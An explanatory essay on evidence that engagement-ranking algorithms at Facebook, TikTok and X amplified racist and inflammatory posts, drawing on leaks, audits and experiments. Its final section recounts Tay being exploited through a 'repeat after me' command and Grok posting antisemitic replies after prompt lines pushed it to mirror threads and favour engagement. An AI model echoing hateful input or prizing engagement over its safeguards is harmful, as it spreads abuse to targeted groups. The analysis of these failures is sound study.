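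The Washington Post reported in 2021 that since 2017 Facebook had given every emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the value of a like. Facebook did this because choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than pressing "like", which suggests that the user cares about the post. However, users can also care about a post because they hate it.

An employee warned early on that favouring controversial posts, including those that made people angry, might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague agreed that it might. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. The company lowered the value of the angry face to four likes in 2018, one and a half in 2020 and zero that September. According to the Post, users then saw less misinformation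 and disturbing content and were just as active on Facebook as before.

This experiment was useful because staff changed the formula's weight on angry reactions and watched the result. It is good evidence that the weight had done harm, but not direct evidence about racism. People can press the angry face under a racist post or under a news report about a racist attack, and the reported findings did not separate the two.

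Political parties gave Facebook similar evidence in 2019. One party in Poland told the company that the change to the feed had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to about 80% negative. The ranking model had therefore changed what people wrote as well as what they saw. This evidence also concerned negative politics in general rather than racist posts specifically.

In 2016, two years before the change to the feed, a Facebook researcher named Monica Lee found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups on the platform, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2020. Many of the posts in those groups were racist. Lee also found that 64% of joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's own recommendation tools, such as "Groups You Should Join".

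People often draw broader conclusions from the 64% figure than it supports. It covers recommendations of groups to join, not the order of posts in the main feed. It also doesn't show whether the recommendation tools favoured extremist groups over others. If recommendations also accounted for 64% of joins to gardening groups, the tools were treating extremist groups like any others. Even then, they would have been introducing a great many people to extremist groups, which is the problem Lee raised with the company. A Facebook spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had learned a lot since 2016 and had changed.

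More documents came out in March 2026, when the BBC broadcast the documentary *Inside the Rage Machine*, based partly on interviews with more than a dozen insiders. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline republished a BBC report on its main findings. Matt Motyl, who ran ranking experiments at Facebook and its parent company Meta between 2019 and 2023, gave the BBC dozens of internal research documents. In one study, staff described how posts that touch on moral beliefs get more reactions, especially when they cause outrage. They wrote, "Given the disproportionate engagement, our algorithms presume that users like that content".

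People inside the company wrote this, and it describes the mistake in the worked example almost exactly. The BBC's report doesn't date the study, but Motyl's account of his work suggests it was done no later than 2023. In another document, staff wrote that ranking by engagement tends to reward negativity, and that some publishers would exploit this and harm their audience's wellbeing.

Motyl also gave the BBC a study of Reels, the short videos that Instagram, another Meta product, launched in 2020 to compete with TikTok. Bullying and harassment were 75% more common in comments on Reels than in comments in the main Instagram feed, hate speech was 19% more common, and violence and incitement were 7% more common. Hate speech includes racism, so this study is more relevant to racist posts than the evidence about the angry face. But Reels had different videos and perhaps different users, so we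 can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from ranking.

A randomised experiment avoids that difficulty. For three months around the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, switched randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. They reported in 2023 that the Facebook users they switched saw fewer posts that were uncivil or contained slurs. This suggests that Facebook's ranking was amplifying such posts even after the angry face had lost its value. However, the switched users on both platforms saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. Facebook was also running emergency measures around the election, so a comparison with its usual feed might have given different results.

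### Relying on the brakes

A company that ranks posts by engagement can try to remove the harmful ones separately. Ding, whose team worked on TikTok's ranking algorithm, compared this arrangement to a car, in which one team builds the engine and trusts another to build good brakes. He called the algorithm's workings a black box and told the BBC, "We have no control of the deep-learning algorithm in itself."

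Ding's team could not choose what the network would learn, or say exactly why it recommended a given video. But the team could choose what the network predicted and how much each prediction counted, and it changed the system almost every week to win more users. Ding said that as this went on, he began to notice more "borderline" posts, which appeared after a user had been watching for a while. In the industry, the term covers legal but harmful material, such as racist, misogynistic and sexualised posts and conspiracy theories. His first-hand account is useful, but it isn't a measurement, and it doesn't separate racist posts from other borderline material. TikTok called the whistleblowers' accounts "fabricated claims" and said that it invests in technology that stops people from ever seeing harmful content.

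The Washington Post reported in November 2021 that Facebook's rules on hate speech were "race-blind", so an insult to white people counted the same as an insult to black people. Facebook's software was good at finding common, simple phrases such as "men are pigs" but much worse at finding rarer and more vicious attacks on minorities. In an April 2020 document, staff classed about 90% of the hate speech subject to removal as contempt or disgust towards white people and men, though it was unclear what period this covered.

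Facebook's researchers thought that treating every group alike caused the trouble. They wanted the software to focus on the worst attacks on the groups that suffered most from them. Facebook adopted part of this plan in late 2020 and lowered the priority of insults aimed at white people, men and Americans. It rejected a more ambitious version. A spokesman told the Post that the rejected part would have led to fewer automatic removals of some other hate speech.

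These documents cover which posts Facebook took down and don't measure what its ranking promoted. But removal affects ranking, because a racist post that gets past the filters still competes for replies. Removing race from the rules did not protect people from racism, and racist posts can likewise still rise under a ranking formula that leaves race out.

A former Meta engineer, whom the BBC called Tim, said that the company had also deliberately stopped limiting harmful but legal posts that users were engaging with. He said his team had worked on reducing borderline content until a senior vice-president made this decision, and he recalled the explanation as "it's because the stock price is down". The main examples in the BBC's report were misogyny and conspiracy theories. Tim is anonymous and his account is the evidence for the decision, but Motyl described the company's priorities similarly.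 He said that safety staff needed the Reels team's agreement to launch new protections, and that the Reels team had reason to refuse because "toxic stuff gets more engagement than non-toxic".

Meta replied, "Any suggestion that we deliberately amplify harmful content for financial gain is wrong." It also pointed to its policies, its spending on safety and its new protections for teenagers.

### X during the 2024 riots

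The clearest public case involving racism concerns X. On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, England. People online quickly claimed the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker who had come to Britain by boat, and gave him a false name. Police said the name was wrong and the suspect had been born in the UK. Over the following days, rioters attacked a mosque, police officers, and hotels and other buildings housing asylum seekers.

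Amnesty reported that posts on X speculating that the attacker was a Muslim, a migrant or a refugee received an estimated 27 million impressions, or appearances on a screen, within 24 hours. It also cited a post in which Lucy Connolly, who had fewer than 9,000 followers, called for people to set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers. The post received 310,000 views, and she later went to prison for it. Amnesty also examined 292 posts and reposts from 3 to 8 August on the account of the far-right activist Tommy Robinson. About 15% of them passed a million views, although he had only around 900,000 followers.

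Amnesty International argued that the formula weights helped explain these numbers. False and inflammatory claims start arguments, and the formula gave replies a high value whatever they were about. Amnesty found no sign, apart from the separate filters, of any check for harm before the ranking model promoted a post.

The published code also multiplied paying subscribers' scores by about four when the system showed their posts to followers and by two when it showed them to other people. Robinson and X's owner, Elon Musk, were both subscribers, and Musk replied to some of Robinson's posts during the riots. If only the author of the dog photo subscribed, a multiplier of four would raise the photo's score to 0.51, above the provocation's 0.3955. If only the racist subscribed, the provocation's score would rise to 1.58. Narayanan warned against reading the multipliers as a fourfold or twofold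 increase in audience. The actual gain could be larger or smaller, and only the company could measure it.

The view counts show that posts spread well beyond their authors' followers, but not how much of that spread came from the ranking model. Posts also spread when followers reshare them and when people search for news during a crisis, and X separately listed the attacker's false name among its trending topics. Amnesty acknowledged that more activity and resharing could account for part of the reach. Its formula weights came from 2023, and it could not know what X was using in July 2024.

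The formula penalizes a post according to the predicted probability that users will report it, which the network can calculate before anybody has done so. This weakens Amnesty's argument that the penalty usually takes effect only after a harmful post has gone viral, because it depends on users reporting the post. If similar posts by the same author have attracted many reports, the prediction may be high from the start. But reports are rare, so the network has fewer examples to learn from, and the author may be new to it. Nobody outside X knows how good those predictions were during the riots.

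Replies may not be the main problem, either. Li and Gao studied posts about the 2024 American election and grouped them by the credibility of the websites they linked to. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement with low-credibility posts and 46.4% with high-credibility ones. These figures suggest that giving replies a high value would tend to limit misinformation. Li and Gao attribute the problem to adding the predictions together, because a post that is predicted to get enough likes and reposts can score highly even if hardly anyone is expected to reply.

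In a simulation of the 2023 system, changing the formula weights did little to reduce the advantage of low-credibility posts and sometimes increased it. A different rule worked better. It held down a post's score until the system predicted a minimum level of replies and quotes, which take more thought than a like.

That rule could backfire with racist provocation if it attracts as many replies as the worked example assumes. Li and Gao sorted posts by the credibility of their links, not by whether they were racist, and many racist posts have no link. To settle the matter for racism, someone would need to compare the replies to a large sample of racist posts with the replies to other posts, and test different formulas on them. Amnesty did not do this either. It reasonably inferred that X's design favours inflammatory racist posts from the formula and from what people did during the riots, but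 it did not measure the connection between the two.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, concluded in October 2024 that social media posts appeared to have contributed to the violence. This conclusion is about the posts and how widely they spread, and would hold even if users alone had spread them.

Amnesty wrote to X on 18 July 2025 to ask whether it had taken emergency measures during the riots and whether it had since changed the system. X did not reply. It has since released newer code, but *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the parts that rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

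### What the companies knew, and when

People who defend the companies often say that nobody expected any of this, which could mean that nobody intended the harm or that nobody foresaw it. Even if both were true at the start, a company could still be at fault if it later found out and carried on. The dates help to separate these possibilities.

| Date | Company | What people there had found or heard | What it concerned |
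|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Facebook | Recommendation tools led many people to extremist groups | Extremism, including racism |
| 2017 | Facebook | A colleague's warning about rewarding controversial posts | Anger and abuse in general |
| 2019 | Facebook | Angry reactions went with toxic posts and misinformation | Anger in general |
| April 2020 | Facebook | Removal software often missed the worst racist attacks | Racism, but in removal |
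| 2020–2024 | TikTok | An engineer noticed more borderline posts | Harmful content in general |
| July 2025 | X | Amnesty's letter about the riots | Racism |

The harm was probably unintended. None of the documents shows a company setting out to promote racism, and the formula could have promoted racist posts without such a plan. Meta's denial that it deliberately amplified harmful content for money is consistent with this. But most of the internal evidence supports a different charge, that the company knew about the effect and accepted too much of it.

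It is much harder to argue that Facebook did not foresee the harm. An employee described the danger soon after the company raised the value of emoji reactions, and Lee had reported on its group recommendations before that. But "possible" is a weak forecast, and a large company receives many warnings about harms that never occur. Facebook's executives might reasonably have disagreed with this one in 2017, but not after the data scientists' finding in 2019.

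From then on, "known but tolerated" fairly describes at least part of what happened. Facebook did respond, but it did not stop rewarding the angry face until September 2020. The Wall Street Journal also reported on an April 2020 memo about a proposal to stop favouring posts that the system predicted people would reshare in long chains. Facebook had already done this for posts about politics and health. According to the memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test a wider version but would not launch it if it reduced meaningful social interactions too much. He was weighing harm against a measure that the company had introduced to make Facebook better for people. The harm was mainly misinformation and divisive posts, so the memo does not show that he knowingly accepted more racism.

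The evidence against TikTok is weaker. Ding's recollection suggests that by 2024 at the latest, engineers could see borderline posts becoming more common, but he gave the BBC no figures, and TikTok disputes all of the whistleblowers' claims.

No comparable set of leaked research exists for X. Twitter audited its own feed before Musk bought the company and found that ranking amplified some political content, but did not establish why. Outside audits followed. The ranking formula gives reports a weight of −369. This does not prove that anyone foresaw racist posts rising during a riot, but it suggests the designers had considered that a post could be both engaging and objectionable.

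The black box explains less of this history than Ding's comment suggests. It may leave an engineer unable to say why the network put a particular racist post at the top of someone's feed, but it doesn't explain why a company would miss the overall pattern. Facebook's researchers found the link between angry reactions and toxic posts without understanding the network's weights. They did need more than engagement data, because a record of a reply doesn't show whether the post was racist. Somebody first had to decide that this was worth knowing and then label the posts.

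X could do the same for the weeks after Southport. It would need to label a sample of posts from that period, then compare how often people saw the racist ones with how often they would have seen them in a chronological feed. X has published no such comparison.

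## Twitter's audit of its own feed, which found an effect but not its cause

Twitter used an experiment it had been running on its users since 2016 to compare how far politicians' posts spread in its ranked feed and in a chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) reported that ranking had helped the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter, which had the code, the trained network and the users' records, but they did not establish why ranking had this effect.

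### Two million users without a ranking model

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it left out a random 1% of its users worldwide. This control group, with nearly 2 million accounts active each day, kept seeing posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers compared them with a random 4% of the other accounts, which had the ranked feed. People who choose a chronological feed tend to differ from people who accept the default, but because Twitter chose both groups at random, those differences didn't bias the comparison.

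The researchers counted a user as having encountered a post if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. A party's reach was the number of users who encountered any of its posts in a given period, such as a day. They then calculated amplification:

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

If a party reached 10% of the chronological group and 15% of the ranked group, its amplification was 50%. Zero means ranking made no difference, and 200% means it tripled the party's reach.

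The study covered 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States, from 1 April to 15 August 2020. Ranking amplified every major party. In Canada, it amplified the Liberals by 43% and the Conservatives by 167%. In Britain, the figures were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The difference between the main left-wing and right-wing parties was statistically significant in every country except Germany. Leaving out prime ministers and other senior government members hardly changed the results.

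These percentages compare each party's reach in the ranked feed with its reach in a chronological feed. They do not mean that more Canadians saw Conservative posts than Liberal ones, since a party with a small audience can gain a lot from ranking and still reach fewer people than its rival.

The researchers also looked at about 100 million posts that linked to American news articles. They found that ranking amplified strongly right-leaning outlets slightly more than strongly left-leaning ones, but the details depended on which media bias ratings they used.

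Huszár and colleagues found no extra amplification for the far left or far right. In countries where such parties had many legislators, such as the AfD in Germany and Vox in Spain, ranking generally amplified them less than it amplified moderate parties. This need not conflict with the evidence about racist posts during the 2024 riots, because the study covered elected politicians, not anonymous accounts posting racist abuse, and concerned Twitter four years earlier, under a different owner. The researchers suggested using a similar method to study hate speech.

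### A party effect that individual politicians did not show

Ranking amplified some individual politicians by up to 400% and reduced the reach of others, but Huszár and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a politician's amplification and their party. A party as a whole could gain more from ranking than other parties even though its members, measured individually, did not.

This is possible because audiences overlap. Suppose there are two parties with two politicians each, and that 1,000 users get the chronological feed and another 1,000 get the ranked feed. In the chronological feed, each politician reaches 10 users, and both members of a party reach the same 10. In the ranked feed, each politician reaches 20, so all four have an amplification of 100%. If the first party's politicians both reach the same 20 users, their party's amplification is also 100%. If the second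 party's politicians have no users in common, their party reaches 40 users and its amplification is 300%.

The researchers said the two results were consistent because audiences overlapped. Part of the difference between parties could therefore lie in which users saw which politicians, so an engineer who examined how the network scored one Conservative's posts might have found nothing unusual.

### Why full access was not enough

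Twitter said in its announcement of the study that it had identified what was happening, but that why it was happening was "a significantly more difficult question to answer" because the pattern came from interactions between people and the platform.

The experiment compared users who had a ranked feed with users who did not. The two feeds differed in several ways, including the network's predictions, the formula that combined them, and the extra posts from accounts the user did not follow. The two groups may also have come to follow different accounts, because one had spent years discovering people through the ranked feed. The amplification figure combined the effects of all these differences.

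Several explanations would fit the Canadian result. Conservative politicians may have written posts that attracted more replies. Their supporters may have been more willing to press "like", or their opponents more eager to argue. The network may also have overestimated how many reactions their posts would get. Huszár and colleagues mentioned earlier research showing that parties use Twitter differently and thought this might explain the gap, but they left the precise mechanism to further study.

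To find the cause, engineers who had read the network's weights would still have needed to know how its predictions, added up over millions of feeds, changed each party's reach.

Twitter said that amplification is a problem if it comes from how the algorithm is built rather than from how people interact with it. That distinction is clear for a rule that an engineer writes, such as a bonus for one party, but much less clear for a network trained on records of what users did. If Conservative voters replied to a lot of posts in 2019, their habit could have become part of how the algorithm was built in 2020.

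Twitter's staff had full access to the system but still didn't know the cause. More experiments would have helped. The staff could have lowered the formula's weight on replies for one random group, removed posts from unfollowed accounts for another, and measured amplification again. Facebook learned what effect the angry face had by changing a single weight in its formula. Twitter's study compared only the complete feeds, and the company said it needed to do more work on the causes.

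Even those experiments would have missed some of the ranked feed's effects, because users in the chronological group still saw posts that people with ranked feeds had chosen to share, and politicians wrote for a platform where most people had ranked feeds. Huszár and colleagues thought this probably made their figures too low. Twitter had also used differences between the two groups to improve the ranked feed, so the system changed during the experiment, partly in response to its results.

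### Angry posts and Elon Musk's attention

Later researchers had less access but avoided one of these difficulties. In February 2023, four months after Musk bought Twitter, Milli and colleagues collected the ranked and chronological feeds of the same 806 American users at the same time. Each user followed the same accounts in both feeds, so differences in whom people followed could not explain the results. They reported in 2025 that the ranked feed contained more emotional posts and more anger and hostility towards out-groups, such as supporters of the other political party. Users did not necessarily prefer these posts.

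*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used the same data to study which accounts gained from ranking. About 77% of the 806 users leaned left, so the main analysis matched the 188 who leaned right with 188 similar users who leaned left. The researchers classified accounts as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral according to which of these users followed them.

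Musk's account gained the most, appearing in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 users and in the ranked feeds of 179. The Associated Press reached 40 fewer users in the ranked feed, and the New York Times 33 fewer. Right-leaning accounts gained in general. In the full sample, even Democrats' ranked feeds featured them about twice as often as expected from the accounts those users followed.

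The researchers then tried to find out whether politics explained these gains. For 2,667 accounts, they used a regression, which estimates how much each trait of an account goes with a change in exposure when the other traits are equal:

change in exposure = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × right-leaning + *b*₂ × left-leaning + *b*₃ × share of agitating posts + *b*₄ × attention from Musk + …

Change in exposure is the number of users who saw the account in the ranked feed minus the number who saw it in the chronological one. The *b*s are the numbers that make the regression fit the data as closely as possible. An agitating post is one that Google's language model Gemini classified as stirring up conflict. An account had Musk's attention if he had replied to it or reposted it since buying the company.

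| Trait of the account | Change in exposure, other traits being equal |
|---|---|
| Attention from Musk | Large gain |
| More agitating posts | Gain |
| Right-leaning | No detectable change |
| Paid verification | No detectable change |
| Left-leaning | Loss |
| Verified as a business or government account | Loss |
| More political posts | Loss |
| More links to other websites | Loss |

Right-leaning accounts had gained exposure, but this advantage disappeared once the regression controlled for the accounts' behavior, their verification and Musk's interactions with them. On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's posts were agitating, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Musk had interacted with 99 of the right-leaning accounts, compared with about 48 expected if his interactions had been unrelated to politics.

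Suppose every agitating account gains ten viewers and every calm account gains none, whatever its politics. If half of right-leaning accounts and a fifth of left-leaning ones are agitating, right-leaning accounts gain an average of five viewers and left-leaning ones gain two. The right's advantage disappears when the two sides are compared among agitating accounts alone or calm accounts alone.

### What these correlations can establish

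The regression makes it less likely that Twitter gave right-leaning accounts a large bonus simply for being right-leaning. If it had, those accounts should still have come out ahead of neutral accounts that behaved similarly. However, left-leaning accounts still lost exposure compared with similar neutral accounts, and the analysis doesn't explain why. The headline result that politics stopped mattering therefore applies only to right-leaning accounts.

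The cause of the gains is harder to determine. Accounts that Musk replied to gained more exposure, perhaps because the ranking system favoured accounts connected to him. But he may have noticed those accounts because the ranking system had already made them prominent in his own feed. Or they may have been posting about current arguments that attracted both Musk and other users. A regression cannot distinguish between these explanations. Efstratiou and colleagues acknowledged that their findings were not necessarily causal and might not apply to other periods.

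The vanished advantage also doesn't clear Twitter of political bias. If the company had decided to promote every account that Musk replied to, right-leaning accounts would have benefited most, since he replied to them most. The regression would have attributed that benefit to Musk's attention and shown no effect of politics. That would describe the rule correctly, but left-leaning users would have had good reason to complain about it.

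The explanation for 2023 may not apply to 2020, when Musk did not yet own Twitter. The findings also differ. Ranking amplified legislators in the earlier study, while accounts with government verification lost exposure in the later one. Efstratiou and colleagues thought that the different dates, countries and definitions of a government account might explain this difference.

A randomised experiment on X gives better evidence of its feed's effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned American users to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Some also used a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts about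 3% more common. Political activists' posts were 27% more common, while news organisations' posts were 58% less common.

The tilt to the right may also have come from a cut in news of all kinds. Posts from liberal news outlets fell from 8.5% of the feed to 3.7%, and those from conservative outlets fell from 3.2% to 1.3%, so both fell by more than half. Because users had more liberal news to begin with, a system that demoted all news equally would still have moved their feeds to the right. This can't be the whole explanation if the regression is right, because left-leaning accounts lost exposure even after it controlled for links and verification.

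Gauthier and colleagues also found that people who switched from a chronological to a ranked feed moved towards conservative positions on some current issues and began to follow more conservative activists. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the accounts they had found through the ranked feed. A chronological feed is therefore an imperfect baseline for anyone who has already used a ranked one, since ranking may have influenced whom they follow.

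The feed has changed since these studies. In August 2026, *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reported newer research that also found that the feed favored provocative posts. Outside researchers can measure such patterns and pay people to switch feeds, and X has offered them its code. But only X can change one part of its ranking system for a random group of users and see whether the pattern changes.

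### What X published in 2026

Twitter's March 2023 release left out the trained network, and NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics noted that other important settings and lists of features were also missing.

Musk promised on 10 January 2026 to publish X's new algorithm within seven days and to update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X published the code around 20 January. The next update came on 15 May, almost four months later, according to X's notes.

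In those notes, X (2026) claimed to have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is information that an engineer chooses to calculate and give to the network, such as how often a user has liked an author's posts. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that an engineer writes into the code. The 2023 network used several thousand features. Its replacement, Phoenix, is a transformer, the kind of network used in language models. X adapted it from Grok, the model behind its chatbot.

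Phoenix takes in a record of what the user has liked, replied to and shared, along with the posts that might appear in the feed. It predicts the probability of 15 reactions to each post, including a reply, a block and a report. It scores each post independently of the other candidates. The system still multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results, as Twitter's did.

X's claim is too strong as a description of the whole feed. The same notes list rules that lower the scores of repeated authors, adjust the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and remove old posts. People at X still choose which reactions to predict and how much each one counts. The claim may be true of the information Phoenix uses to judge relevance, but outsiders could not confirm this from the code. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, the developer Aras found that the May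 release lacked a shared module that the system needs, including the part that prepares requests to Phoenix. The release contained code for guessing a user's gender, but not enough to establish what X does with the guess.

The May release also included a small, trained version of Phoenix with two layers, so that people could run the ranking process themselves and check how the calculation works. But this version is smaller than the network X uses and has different weights, so it may rank a racist post quite differently. People would therefore learn little about the real feed by testing it.

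The January release had already drawn criticism for what it left out. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* pointed out that readers could see that a reply raised a post's score and a block lowered it, but not by how much. X had also withheld the weights inside Phoenix and the data used to train it. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the release did little to help anyone understand how X worked, although Musk called it a victory for transparency.

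### Preferences that moved from the code to the weights

Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, made a more basic criticism in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. He argued that earlier versions of the code had openly contained preferences for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republicans. In the new version, he said, such preferences are in the trained model instead. If the model has learned that anger gets reactions, Musk does not need to tell programmers to promote his views.

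The first part of this argument probably overstates what the old code did. The code contained labels for posts by Musk and for users who were Democrats or Republicans, but Efstratiou and colleagues thought Twitter probably used these for testing and monitoring. Engineers can use such a label to count how many people see Republican posts without promoting those posts.

Wiedemann's main point is sound, since published code does not reveal what a network has learned. But in January 2026 he could not inspect Phoenix's weights, so he used how people behave on social media to infer what it had learned. The evidence from 2023 makes his inference plausible.

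Removing hand-engineered features simplifies the code but may make the system harder to check. Someone with access to the 2023 network could have changed one named feature and seen how the score changed, much as the pneumonia researchers could have switched asthma from "no" to "yes". A record of thousands of likes and replies may clearly reveal a person's politics, but it has no single entry for politics that a tester could change.

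Kumari, in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, reported that X's release of 13 August 2026 was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one and included the formula weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that under one of these weights, copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it, and wrote that the feed was no longer an almost complete black box.

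| Release | Main things published | Main things missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Ranking code, formula weights | Trained network, training data |
| January 2026 | Design and code of the new system | Formula weights, trained network, training data |
| May 2026 | Small demonstration model, more code | Formula weights, live network, some necessary code |
| August 2026 | Formula weights, filtering code | Live network's weights, Grok systems that predict rule-breaking |

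Antipov's description is fair for the formula, since anyone can now work out how X would combine a given set of predictions and see when the company changes its priorities. But the predictions come from Phoenix, and *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, lists the live network's weights among the things X kept private. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reported that X said outside researchers had trained and run Phoenix independently. That is a good test of whether the code works, but a network that researchers train themselves has its own weights and may not have learned the same things as X's.

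With the live weights, researchers could give Phoenix one user's history and two versions of a post, one polite and one insulting, and compare the predicted replies. They could repeat this for thousands of users and calculate how far the formula would move each version up the feed. This would measure the effect of an insult on a post's ranking much more directly than a regression on accounts can. Finding out how that effect changes what politicians write and whom people follow would still require an experiment on the live platform, which only X can run.

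## Tay and Grok, two chatbots that posted racist messages

A chatbot with a social media account writes its own posts, whereas a ranking model can only promote what people have written. In March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within hours it was posting racist messages. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the same platform, by then called X. Both companies said they had tested their chatbots before release, and both apologised. Microsoft blamed an attack by users, while xAI blamed three lines of text that it had identified by experiment.

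### Tay's day on Twitter

Microsoft's research arm and its Bing search team released Tay on 23 March 2016 (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Tay imitated a young, good-natured American woman and was meant to entertain. It began posting racist messages the same day (Ingram, 2016, *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*), and Microsoft took it offline within 24 hours of the launch.

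In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". That Friday, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post. He wrote that the team had built filters, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested Tay under different conditions. He said they had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

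Lee's post did not identify the weakness. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, reported that Microsoft had traced it to a command that made Tay post any message a user wrote after "repeat after me".

A week later, on 30 March, Microsoft accidentally released Tay again while testing it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay posted about drugs, and Microsoft shut it down a second time.

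### Dictated posts and composed posts

The "repeat after me" command completely explains some of Tay's posts. A program of a few lines could repeat users' messages without a neural network or any training data. Its programmer would know exactly why it had posted a slur and could fix it by deleting the command.

But Tay also wrote offensive posts that nobody had dictated. According to eWeek, it began by parroting users and ended up generating racially and politically charged posts of its own. A screenshot of a post alone doesn't show whether Tay was parroting a user, so a reader also needs to see the message it was answering.

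People usually explain the posts Tay composed by saying that it learned racism from its users. Microsoft had encouraged this idea before anything went wrong by claiming on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported. Later accounts are more definite. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes Tay as refining its conversational model with people's responses, and *Chatbot Deployment Considerations for Application-Agnostic Human-Machine Dialogues* (2025) describes it as training on the messages users sent. Microsoft never published the details that would confirm either account.

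"Learning from users" could mean at least three things. Tay's software might have stored users' phrases and reused them as replies to other people. It might have used the earlier messages in a conversation as context for its next reply, as chatbots do today, without changing permanently. In that case, only people who sent Tay racist messages, or joined a conversation containing them, would have received racist replies. Or Microsoft might have retrained Tay's weights on incoming messages, which could have changed its replies to everyone, even on subjects no troll had mentioned.

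Microsoft could have tested these explanations by giving the same questions to a copy of Tay saved before the launch and to the version it took offline. If both gave the same racist replies, learning from users was not the cause. Microsoft did not publish the results of any such test, so nobody outside the company can say how much Tay learned from its users during its day on Twitter.

### Grok's posts and xAI's explanation

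Grok answers in public when an X user mentions it in a post. Like most chatbots, it has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before each conversation. The system prompt is part of the model's input, so a company can change a chatbot's behaviour within minutes by editing the prompt, without retraining the model. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education non-profit CivAI, made this point to Fortune (2025) as Grok's answers were becoming more right-wing.

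xAI had already had trouble with Grok's prompt. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt. It then began publishing Grok's prompts. The events of July followed quickly.

| Date in 2025 (Pacific time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that Grok has improved "significantly" |
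| 5–6 July | Users see strange and antisemitic replies; xAI adds a line about political incorrectness to the published prompt |
| 7 July, about 11 pm | An update adds a set of outdated instructions to Grok's input |
| 8 July, 3:13 pm | xAI switches off Grok's replies on X |
| 9 July | Grok 4 replaces Grok 3 |
| 11 July | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation |

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", after a villain in a 1992 video game. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* reported that it also told users to notice how often people with Jewish surnames were supposedly political radicals. Users had provoked only some of these replies.

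xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduced, was that the update of 7 July had caused software around the model to add the outdated instructions. They were active for 16 hours. xAI said the fault was independent of the language model itself, and picked out three lines:

- one telling Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct";
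- one telling it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply;
- one telling it to reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok prioritize being engaging over its other instructions. The line about tone in particular led it to go along with hateful posts earlier in a thread instead of refusing.

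xAI described its usual precautions too. It tests each new model alone and then again inside the X chatbot, with the system prompt and imitations of the kinds of people who use X. But the update of 7 July changed the software that supplied the instructions. A company can test a model and a prompt thoroughly and then have other code add eleven lines to the prompt.

### Removing the instructions one at a time

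xAI found the three lines through what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation is a test in which researchers remove one part of a system and see what changes. Here, the parts were lines of instructions. A tester gives Grok the full instructions and a post that drew an antisemitic reply, then deletes one line and tries the same post again. Grok's replies vary even when its input doesn't, so the tester has to repeat each version many times and count.

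xAI published no counts, so the numbers in this example are invented:

| Instructions given to the model | Antisemitic replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All 11 lines | 40 |
| Without the line about offending people | 6 |
| Without the line about tone | 10 |
| Without the line about sounding human | 14 |
| Without a line forbidding links | 41 |
| Without the first three of these lines | 1 |

Deleting the line about links makes no difference beyond chance, while deleting any one of the other three prevents most of the antisemitic replies. The tester has found causes of the behaviour without looking at the model's weights. Instructions are even easier to test this way than the pneumonia network's inputs because they are in plain English. xAI also already knew which behaviour to look for, because users had found it.

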